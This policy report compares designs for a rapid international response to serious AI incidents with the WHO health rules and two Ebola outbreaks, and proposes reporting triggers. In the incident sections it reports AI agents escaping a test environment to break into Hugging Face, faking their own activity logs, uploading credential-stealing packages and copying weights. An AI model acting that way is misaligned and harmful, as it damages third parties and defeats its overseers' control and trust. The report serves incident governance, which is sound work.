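# Designing a rapid international response to a serious AI incident: lessons from Ebola and the emergency health rules

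## Background: the problem and what the health rules offer

A serious AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes severe harm or comes close to causing it. It is cross-border if its effects or its containment involve more than one state. A near miss is an event that could have caused severe harm but was stopped or did not spread. No international body is responsible for receiving reports of such events, and no treaty specifies who must be notified, how quickly, or who may declare an emergency.

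The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which states report disease outbreaks and other health events to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. States have worked under them through several emergencies, including the West Africa Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 and the Ebola emergency that WHO declared in May 2026. This experience makes the IHR an obvious model to try for AI incidents, though how well they fit AI is debatable.

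### How harm crosses a border

AI developers usually run their systems in a limited number of data centres and sell access over the internet, so customers, and anyone the systems harm, may live anywhere. Many of the products they now sell are agents, which run programs, log in to other services and work through long tasks with little supervision. An agent can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one in the same building, and AI agents got into computer systems in other countries this way more than once in 2026.

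Harm also spreads through shared suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. AI played no part in that failure, but an AI system that broke into a supplier with as many customers could cause equally widespread damage.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) sort possible AI crises into malicious use, malfunction and systemic failure in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House. Their examples include a small group engineering a pathogen with AI help, a cascading failure of AI-controlled power grids, and an outage at the main AI providers that also takes down banks and hospitals. They expect one kind of crisis to set off another, as when a cyberattack starts a market panic. The leading AI companies are overwhelmingly in the United States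 and China. In an incident, most countries would therefore be affected states, where the harm occurs, and would depend for information on the home state, where the developer is based.

A response involves five tasks:

- **Notice.** Notification is the duty to tell a named authority about an event. For this each state needs a contact point, an office that can send and receive notices at all hours.
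- **Declaration.** This is a formal finding that an event is an international emergency, and it sets agreed actions in motion. Notification comes earlier and does not depend on it. Most of the events that states notify should never get as far as a declaration.
- **Action.** Responders may have to shut a system down, repair software or send specialists, and somebody has to pay.
- **Evidence.** Investigators need the records of what the system did, and much of this material may lie in another country.
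- **Ethics review.** Independent reviewers examine whether an emergency measure or a piece of research is acceptable, before it begins or soon after. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) began trials of experimental treatments and vaccines in the middle of the West Africa epidemic, according to MSF's *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015). An AI counterpart might be a hurried patch to software on which patients' lives depend.

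"Incident body" is shorthand for the international body, not yet in existence, that would receive the notices and could declare an emergency.

### The health rules in plain words

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the World Health Organization's (WHO's) rules. Under them, WHO's Director-General can raise the alarm by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO's *International Health Regulations* overview page lists 196 countries as bound by the rules, and a later accession has made it 197.

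A state that learns of an unusual health event on its territory assesses it with a standard decision tool. If the event may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, through an office that WHO can reach at any time. WHO can also pick up reports from other sources and ask the state to verify them. The Director-General then considers whether the event is extraordinary, whether it puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and whether it may need a coordinated response. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises on these questions and on what states should do. WHO's question-and-answer page *Emergencies* (2019) explains that the Director-General makes the final decision.

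A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states on health measures, including those affecting travel and trade. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Since September 2025 the rules have also included a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It applies only to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

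States are therefore legally required to notify WHO, but the advice that follows is not binding, and no one enforces even the duty to notify. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the review of how the rules performed in the 2009 influenza pandemic, listed this lack of enforcement among their main shortcomings in the National Academies' *Lessons from Past Outbreaks* (2016), the summary of a US workshop. He also saw a conflict between WHO's role as the world's moral voice on health and its duty to serve the states that authorise its budget. An AI incident body funded by governments would probably face the same conflict.

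The history of the health rules suggests that work on an AI regime should start before a crisis. The 1969 version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO began a revision in the mid-1990s, and its main ideas were ready when SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, broke out in late 2002. States adopted the broader rules in 2005. David Heymann, a public health specialist who recounted this history at the workshop, thought it lucky that the plan had come before the crisis. Drawing on finance and cyber security, Wilkinson and colleagues similarly conclude that reform after a crisis goes best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist.

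### The epidemic of 2013–2016

The table lists the main dates of the West Africa epidemic with the totals reported at the time. The first count comes from WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2014) and the last from WHO (2016). The figures in between come from an MSF press release (*Guinea*), a Sentinel-Tribune news report (*Ebola cases rise in Africa as doctors sound alarm*), the National Academies and a WHO statement (2014).

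| Date | Event | Reported total at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | First case, in Guinea | Nobody yet recognises the disease |
| 23 March 2014 | WHO publishes Guinea's notification | 49 cases, 29 deaths |
| 31 March 2014 | MSF calls the outbreak "unprecedented" | 122 suspected cases, 78 deaths (Guinea) |
| 21 June 2014 | MSF calls it "out of control" | 567 cases, 350 deaths |
| 8 August 2014 | WHO declares a PHEIC | About 1,400 cases, 800 deaths (July) |
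| 19 September 2014 | The UN creates an emergency mission | Over 5,500 cases, over 2,500 deaths |
| 29 March 2016 | The PHEIC ends | |
| June 2016 | Guinea and Liberia declare the last flare-up over | 28,616 cases, 11,310 deaths |

The virus spread for more than three months before anyone identified it, compared with an average of two months in the previous eight outbreaks. A laboratory in Europe confirmed Ebola only a week after the alarm reached MSF on 14 March. But 138 days then passed between the public notification and the PHEIC. The reported total doubled about every 27 days on average from 22 March to 19 September, so those 138 days spanned roughly five doublings.

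This figure is rough because the count was disputed. In June, Sierra Leone's government told WHO to report only laboratory-confirmed deaths. An earlier declaration would not have been enough by itself. That month MSF asked for medical staff, training and contact tracing, and by its own account got almost none of it.

Three reforms followed. In 2016 WHO set up a Health Emergencies Programme so that it could run operations in an outbreak as well as give advice. By that November its contingency fund had $33.7 million in contributions and pledges, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise*. The 2024 amendments to the IHR added the category of pandemic emergency, and WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* lists them as in force for 184 of the 197 parties. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 covers access to pathogens and the supply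 of health products, among other things. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, notes that it cannot enter into force until states ratify it.

### Where the comparison holds

An epidemic keeps growing while officials deliberate, whereas an earthquake does most of its damage before any official hears of it. An intrusion in which an AI agent moves from one victim to the next grows like an epidemic. Such growth can also go unnoticed. In May 2014, Ebola cases appeared to fall in Guinea and Liberia while an undetected outbreak was building up in Sierra Leone, and that outbreak later reignited the epidemic across the border. The parallel covers only incidents that spread. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may do all its harm at once, and a rule about early notice would then serve mainly to prevent a repetition.

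The reluctance to report outbreaks applies almost unchanged to AI incidents. WHO's chief spokesperson disputed MSF's description of the Ebola outbreak as "unprecedented" the day after MSF made it. Guinean media then reported in May 2014 that the country's president had accused MSF of spreading panic to raise funds. In Sierra Leone, the health ministry and its partners at Kenema hospital refused to give MSF their data or contact lists. MSF attributes governments' reluctance to fear of public panic and of losing visitors and investors.

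AI developers also have investors, and Wilkinson and colleagues describe strong commercial reasons for them to withhold what they know about their systems. They also describe a more legitimate security reason, which is that publishing a vulnerability before it is fixed invites attack. Liberia's government was open about the surge in Ebola cases that summer, yet few outsiders came to help, which suggests that rules calling for openness have to offer something in return.

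The capacity to respond was unequal in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and it is at least as unequal in AI. Few people anywhere were trained to recognise Ebola, and the virus broke out where three countries with weak health services meet. In AI, even rich governments lag behind the companies. The United Kingdom gave its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Most developing countries have no advanced AI industry and would have few people able to investigate an incident.

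### Where it fails

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, ministries, hospitals and charities in the affected countries held the blood samples and patient lists. After an AI incident, a private company, quite possibly a foreign one, would hold most of the evidence, and regulators often lack the legal power to make it disclose anything. The International Health Regulations (IHR) rely on each state to report events on its own territory. That design fits AI incidents poorly, because the state where the harm occurs may know the least about its cause. A rule copied word for word from the IHR would leave out the company's home state, where the best information is.

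A developer can stop an AI agent that runs on its own servers, perhaps within minutes, whereas health officials have no way to switch off a virus like Ebola. The developer loses this advantage once somebody else has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, because shutting down the original does not stop the copies. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves may steal others.

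Rivalry and military secrecy also matter more for AI than for health. The United States and China each treat AI as a source of national power, and Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. A government whose military system had failed might fear that reporting the failure honestly would help its rival. Governments sometimes withhold health information too. China did not report the first SARS cases, and WHO took the unusual step of criticising it in public. But the records of an advanced AI system might reveal much more about a country's strength than an Ebola sample would.

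AI also has no agreed equivalent of the laboratory test that confirmed Ebola from samples within days. The first signs of an incident may look like an ordinary outage or a human hacker's work, and the company that built a model holds most of the means of examining it. But the Ebola test had limits, because it could confirm only cases that investigators had found and sampled. Investigations in Sierra Leone came back negative that spring, and the country had no confirmed case until 26 May, by which time MSF found it was too late.

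Speed is probably the largest difference between Ebola and an AI incident. Ebola spread through travel and funerals, and cases took weeks to double, whereas software can spread in hours. The Emergency Committee met by teleconference over two days in August 2014 (WHO, 2014), which was a reasonable pace for a disease. During a fast intrusion, a delay of that length could do more harm than the committee's advice would prevent. The order of steps in the IHR may still work for AI, but the time limits need to be recalculated.

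Other fields handle some of these points better. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, states adopted a convention that obliges a country where a nuclear accident happens to warn the countries its radiation may reach. The health rules place no such duty on the source country. In aviation, investigators from the state where an aircraft crashed work with colleagues from the states that designed, built and registered it, and they try to find causes rather than assign blame. Home and affected states would need much the same arrangement after an AI incident. Cyber security is the closest technical match, because national response teams already exchange warnings, and governments strengthened their cyber authorities after the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. If an AI incident is essentially a break-in, these teams might do more good in the first days than anything modelled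 on WHO. Yet the nuclear convention covers a limited set of facilities that governments know well, air investigators arrive after the crash, and nobody in the cyber networks can declare an emergency on behalf of all states. The health rules combine notification, declaration and recommended action in one sequence, and their failures are on public record. These are reasons to use them as the framework and add parts from the other three fields, but the argument rests on analogy and no one has tried the combination.

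### A worked case

The following incident is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. An AI agent run by a developer in State A breaks into a company in State B that supplies software to hospitals. On day 0 the incident affects 10 organisations, and the number doubles every two days. A hospital in B notices on day 2. The developer recognises its own agent on day 4. Hospitals in States C and D use the same software. After *t* days the number of organisations affected is

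N(t) = 10 × 2^(t/2)

until targets run out. The formula gives 20 organisations when the hospital notices, 40 when the developer recognises its agent, 320 on day 10 and 1,280 on day 14. One day's delay multiplies the total by the square root of two, or about 1.4, and a two-day consultation doubles it. The five doublings that fitted into the 138 days before the Ebola declaration would take ten days.

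A real intrusion would not follow such a smooth curve. It might hit all the supplier's customers in one night, or slow down early as defenders fixed the vulnerability. If there were only 1,000 organisations to reach, the formula would stop working before day 14.

What each party knows matters as much as the count. On day 2, the hospital can see that something is wrong but has no reason to suspect an AI agent abroad. On day 4, the developer knows the source and can stop the agent if it runs only on the developer's own servers. State B may still be looking for a human intruder, and States C and D may have heard nothing. No treaty obliges the developer or State A to tell them.

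## Deciding which events must be reported

A duty to notify must cover enough events that governments hear of an incident before the damage is obvious, but few enough that the office receiving the notices can read them all. The International Health Regulations identify reportable events with a short list and four general questions. The AI laws now in force mostly require a report only after harm has happened, so one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 did not have to be reported under California's law.

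### The decision tool in the health rules

Annex 2 of the IHR contains the tool that states use to assess an event. A state must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
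4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are "yes", the state must report the event. This is a lower bar than the test for declaring an emergency. Officials must always work through the questions for certain other diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, and for events of unknown cause.

The Ebola outbreak in Guinea easily met this standard. More than half of the patients in the first public count had died, and the country had never recorded an Ebola outbreak, so the event was both serious and unusual, even without considering the risk of spread across the border. The unexplained deaths of the preceding months might also have qualified, since the questions do not depend on a diagnosis. But somebody has to notice and assess an event, and for three months nobody recognised the disease.

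The list of three reportable diseases in force before 2005 left out Ebola and HIV, which scientists identified after 1969. SARS was not on it either, so China did not break those rules by failing to report the first cases. A list of named diseases also works only once doctors can make a diagnosis, which they can't do at first for a new disease. The list also gave governments a reason to avoid naming a disease, because a country that announced plague or cholera could expect others to turn away its goods and travellers.

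States kept a short list in 2005 because it is quick to apply and leaves little room for dispute. They added the questions to cover events they had not foreseen. AI changes faster than infectious disease, so an AI regime that relied on a list alone would probably become outdated sooner.

### The definitions in force

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49). It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

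- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Two reporting duties rely on this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 55 to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one aim of the Article 73 duty, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns quickly. A definition that requires death or damage serves that aim badly. The draft narrows the definition further, because providers need to report breaches of fundamental rights only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale, according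 to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The draft also leaves out the Article 55 duty, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* points out, and that duty is the most relevant to a company such as OpenAI.

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their developers must report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four things:

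- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion
- loss of control over a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

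New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. New York's bill was broader before the governor signed it, when it required reports even where there was only a potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

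California's definition may soon change. The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents. The current thresholds stand until the legislature amends the statute.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the breach to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In California, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local.

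The Californian result follows from the wording. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the category for deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, split that category into its parts:

- **Deception of the developer.** This was uncertain, because the public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Behaviour outside a test designed to provoke it.** This was arguably satisfied. OpenAI was measuring skill at hacking in a closed environment and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company.
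- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest part to show, since the breach was a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

Outside investigators have since reported that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that the incident involved deception. The last condition is still vague, and it requires a developer to judge how much the incident reveals about catastrophic risk before anyone outside has the facts. Arnold and Llerena object that reports exist to produce this information, so the law should not require it before a report is filed.

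The European case is more complicated. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026; also published on Lawfare) finds that the wording of Article 3(49) alone would probably not have required a report. Only "serious harm to property" was plausibly relevant, and property here appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. One of their examples is a model that copies its own weights out, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed has a similar trigger, but neither the code nor the guidelines are binding.

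It is also unclear whether the Act applied. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's role brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, reads the Act more narrowly. It relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and that lawyers disagree about a model that escapes from a closed test into real systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply as soon as a company deploys a system internally.

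LawAI's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but it depends on non-binding guidance and on the fact that a released model happened to be involved. An incident with only internal models could go unreported. Two other cases suggest that companies have considerable discretion. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI filed no formal report about this, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The company did file one about agents that took over a German wiki, although nobody has shown measurable harm there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

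LawAI's proposed amendments for California would remove much of this uncertainty. A developer would have to report any theft of unreleased weights, any case of a model circumventing its controls, and any autonomous cyberattack by a model, even if no harm resulted. These events are observable, so a duty officer could recognise them without having to work out whether they could lead to catastrophe. Using observable events is even more important in an international definition than in a state law, because officials in several legal systems would have to apply the definition in the same way within hours.

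### An eight-step test for international escalation

National definitions settle what a company owes its own regulator. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, took up the international question of when an incident needs a response from more than one state. They drew on rules from health, nuclear safety, aviation, finance and cyber security, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria. An assessor takes them in order:

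1. **AI causation.** Was AI a causal factor, and with what confidence? If it was not, the assessor discards the incident.
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads straight to escalation.
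4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containment need international coordination?
7. **Irreversible harm across borders.** Does permanent damage in one jurisdiction have consequences in others?
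8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or jurisdictions share?

Each event gets one of three results. "Escalate" means that states need to coordinate, and it usually follows either immediate escalation or harm at one of the top two levels combined with spread across borders. "Alert" means that states should share information or offer help, and it suits near misses and incidents that matter across borders but aren't severe. Everything else is "discard".

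In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado explain that some events are exempt from the assessment of harm because the time to intervene is short and nobody can trace the whole path from the event to the damage. The same reasoning supports the health rules' list of diseases that must always be reported.

The framework ignores intent, which responders can rarely establish early on. The health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The framework also drops novelty as a separate criterion, whereas Annex 2 of the health rules keeps it. Keeping it is better, because an unusual event is often the first sign of a danger nobody has yet categorized, and officials can judge whether something surprises them before they can judge its severity.

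Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents to determine at which step each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They also varied facts such as the number of countries affected to find where the result would change.

| Incident | Result | Main reason or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
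| Mass creation of non-consensual sexual images with Grok | Escalate | Many small harms judged together |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Many small harms judged together |
| Coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
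| Reported use of AI for military targeting by Israel | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

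The framework worked best where an incident had a clear start, severe harm and an identifiable AI role. The Hugging Face breach happened after this work, but it would probably have gone straight to escalation as a loss of developer control, a very different result from California's.

### Four faults in the present rules

The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the laws. The most serious is that they require confirmed harm before an event must be reported, even though the danger begins earlier. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but can't see how the thief uses the copy. People later harmed may never connect the harm to the theft. Neither the developer nor the victims would then have enough information to report under a rule that requires harm. In Gomez and colleagues' analysis, only the deception category in SB 53 clearly applies without confirmed harm.

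Another fault is judging incidents one at a time, which can hide their combined harm. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. A single image might score two or three on the five-level scale, so an assessor judging each one separately would never escalate the case. The EU's financial rules, known as DORA, already address a similar problem by requiring firms to count computer incidents with the same root cause together.

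Thresholds can also be impossible to test in practice. A developer's engineers cannot readily tell from their data whether an incident breached an EU obligation on fundamental rights. California's thresholds are clear but very high. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical breach that documentably harms many of its 10,000 victims yet falls far below them. DORA again offers a middle way, with thresholds that include 100,000 affected clients or 10% of users, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two EU states, and losses above €100,000. An AI regime could adopt the idea of several modest, measurable thresholds, but it could not simply copy DORA's figures, because an intrusion that doubles every two days would grow by about 40% before reaching the 24-hour threshold.

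The last fault is to treat a continuing harm as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people at the time, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This problem has no start date and is always present across borders, so a rule about cross-border harm would trigger either every day or never. Gomez and colleagues recommend the method banks use for fraud, which is to measure the normal level of losses and react when losses move beyond an agreed tolerance. For AI, this would require common definitions of harm, continuous measurement and enough data for a baseline. The companies hold nearly all the data and define the harms differently, so an incident body would have to build up to this method.

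### How far to trust the test

These results come from a desk exercise in which the framework's developers chose the incidents, applied their own criteria and judged whether the answers were right. They acknowledge that ten cases cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might decide differently. At least one result shows how much room they had for judgement. The paper states that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm, but reports that both passed the severity step, which requires level 4. The developers seem to have judged the combined harm to be severe and let that judgement override the scale.

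The exercise also cannot measure how often the criteria would raise a false alarm, because all ten incidents had already attracted attention and none was an ordinary outage or a routine hack. A fairer test would give the criteria to duty officers from several countries, mix real incidents with harmless ones, and reveal the facts hour by hour. The four faults are better supported than the framework, since a reader can check most of them against the wording of the laws.

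### Near misses and the risk of overload

Gomez and colleagues compared AI with aviation and finance and found that no binding AI framework requires companies to report near misses. Several proposals would change this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, puts near misses first among its seven recommendations. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government testers, and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and lists discovering new risks as one use of reports. Near misses are especially valuable in a field with few disasters to study, because they can reveal a weakness that may do harm the next time.

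One objection to a broad reporting rule is that the useful reports would be lost among the rest. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to collect a report on every security breach at an AI company. Hugging Face alone logged more than 17,000 events during the five-day intrusion, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. A reporting system that counted each of those events separately would quickly become useless.

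Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 near-miss notices arrive each year and ten of them point to a real danger for other countries. Staff correctly flag nine of the ten, but they also flag 5% of the harmless notices. They then have nine good warnings among about 109 flagged notices, or one in 12. If a tighter definition cut the total to 400 notices without losing any of the ten, the same staff would have nine good warnings among about 29, or nearly one in three. Better definitions can therefore help as much as better staff, but this example assumes that the tighter definition loses none of the ten, and nobody has the data to test that assumption for AI.

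Keeping the first notice very short can limit the burden of reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law can impose a light reporting duty for a wide range of events and require detailed reports for a narrower group. They also suggest periodic reports for events that are informative but not urgent. On balance, there is a strong case for including near misses in which a safeguard failed and the same weakness could exist elsewhere. A blocked attempt that revealed nothing new can wait for a periodic report.

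### A draft trigger list

The draft below adapts Annex 2 to AI, using the immediate triggers from Gomez and colleagues and the observable events proposed by LawAI. It is based on analogy, and nobody has tested it.

A state would always notify the incident body if one of these events occurred, whether or not anyone had yet suffered harm:

- An AI agent enters a computer system without permission and without a person having directed it to do so.
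- Somebody copies the weights of one of the most capable models without authorisation, or the model copies them itself.
- The developer or operator of an AI system cannot stop it.
- A model in real use gives substantial help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

For any other event in which AI might plausibly have played a part, officials would answer four questions:

1. Is the harm serious, or would it become serious if the event continued?
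2. Is the event unusual or unexpected, for example because a system got round a safeguard?
3. Could it spread to organisations in other states?
4. Does stopping or explaining it require help from another state?

The fourth question replaces the one about travel and trade, which has no close equivalent for AI. An event would require a notice if at least two answers were "yes" and at least one of those concerned harm. Annex 2 has no such harm condition. It seems necessary here because almost anything online can spread abroad and need foreign help to explain, so without it a great many minor events would have to be reported.

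Three further rules deal with the faults described above. Events within 30 days that appear to have the same cause would count as one, though the 30 days are a placeholder that trials should adjust. A near miss would need a notice only if a safeguard had failed and others might share the weakness, and the notice could be short. For a continuing harm, a state would report a marked rise above the usual level once there was an agreed way to measure it.

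The Hugging Face breach would fall under the first item on the list. The RubyGems uploads are less clear-cut, since anyone may submit a package to a public registry. But the attempts to steal credentials were potentially serious and OpenAI had presumably not expected them, so the questions would cover them even if the list did not.

### The worked case on days 0, 2 and 4

In the worked case, an AI agent run by a developer in State A breaks into a hospital-software supplier in State B. The table compares the draft list with Gomez and colleagues' framework and California's definition, assuming that nobody directed the agent to attack and that no injuries are known.

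| Day | Organisations affected | What people know | Draft list | Eight-criterion framework | SB 53 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Nothing | No notice | No assessment | No report |
| 2 | 20 | A hospital in B has a fault of unknown cause | State B notifies, if AI is a plausible cause | Probably discard, for lack of a known AI role | No report |
| 4 | 40 | The developer recognises its agent | State A notifies at once | Escalate | Probably no report |

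The event meets the first item on the list on day 0, but no reporting trigger can work until somebody notices the event. Only better detection can shorten that two-day delay.

Day 2 is the hardest case to decide. The fault at the hospital is unexpected and could be serious, so two answers are "yes" and one of them concerns harm. But an ordinary ransomware attack on the same supplier would give the same answers, and the incident body cannot handle every ransomware attack. The decision therefore depends largely on what makes AI a "plausible" cause. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company because the attack was sophisticated, although it could not tell which model was responsible. A hospital would seldom have that expertise, but the national cyber response team might recognise the speed and volume of an automated intrusion. A reasoned suspicion recorded by that team should be enough. The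 notice would then go out as "cause unknown, possibly AI", and States C and D could check their own copies of the software while only 20 organisations were affected.

State B may also receive the information through a data breach report. If the intruder reached patient records, European and British data protection rules could require the hospital to file one even though no human attacker was involved, as HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains. The report would go to a data protection authority, which today has no reason to pass it to an office concerned with AI, so State B would need to set up a link between the two bodies.

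By day 4 the developer knows that its agent entered another company's system, so the list requires a notice even if nobody has estimated the harm. California's definition would probably still not apply unless someone had been injured or the agent's conduct met every part of the deception category. The EU definition might apply if State B were a member and the disruption to its hospitals were both serious and irreversible, or if the AI Office treated the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach. Lawyers could argue about either condition for more than two days, and the number of affected organisations doubles to 80 within two days.

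If the supplier's own defences had stopped the agent on day 0, there would have been no victims, and a harm-based law would not have applied. Under the draft list, the developer would still have had to report the attempt after discovering it, because the agent had escaped the developer's control. States C and D would have received a short notice naming the software, and could have looked for the same weakness before another agent did.

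## Detecting an incident and checking the first reports

A duty to report has no effect until somebody notices an event and suspects what it is. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, health workers were dying while the local laboratory's tests for the disease came back negative. At OpenAI that summer, staff saw signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company did not recognise its agents as the intruders until a week after the intrusion ended.

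### The 2026 outbreak before its confirmation

The outbreak was detected in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) where conflict and gold mining cause many people to move around. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species than the one behind the West Africa epidemic. Investigators initially identified the earliest suspected case as a health worker who fell ill in late April and died in the town of Bunia.

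Local staff considered Ebola. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the DRC's national biomedical research centre, told the US public radio station WUWF (2026) that the laboratory in Bunia tested the first samples on 30 April and found nothing. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) dates the first samples to 5 May instead. The sources agree that the results were negative because the laboratory used GeneXpert, an automated machine whose Ebola test detects only the Zaire species (MSF Access, *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak*, 2026). This test was a reasonable first choice because only one of the DRC's 16 earlier outbreaks had involved the Bundibugyo species, but a negative result could not rule out Ebola disease.

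On 5 May, WHO's office in the DRC learned from social media posts of a cluster of severe illness and deaths in the mining area of Mongbwalu. WHO's risk assessment, reposted as *#Bundibugyo virus disease, #DRC (with exportation to #Uganda)* (2026), gives this account and lists slow verification by the authorities among the reasons for concern. Four health workers in Mongbwalu had died within four days. A rapid response team completed its field investigation on 13 May, and 20 samples that had tested negative in Bunia went to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away. Eight contained a virus of the Ebola group. The authorities notified WHO on 14 May, and sequencing identified the species the next day.

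By then officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths (WHO, 2026), and an infected traveller had died in Kampala. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 17 May.

WHO wrote of a "four-week detection gap", although the dates it gave are only 19 days apart. Both figures were too low, because the outbreak began in February, three months before it was declared, according to sequencing results that WHO's Africa director, Mohamed Janabi, described to reporters in August. He said doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. By August the outbreak had killed more than 2,000 people, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026). Any estimate of delay that starts from the first known case is likely to be too short, because investigators may not yet have found earlier cases.

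The 2026 outbreak went undetected for about as long as the one in Guinea in 2013–2014, but for a different reason. In Guinea nobody had thought of Ebola, whereas in 2026 staff suspected the right disease but the test falsely reassured them.

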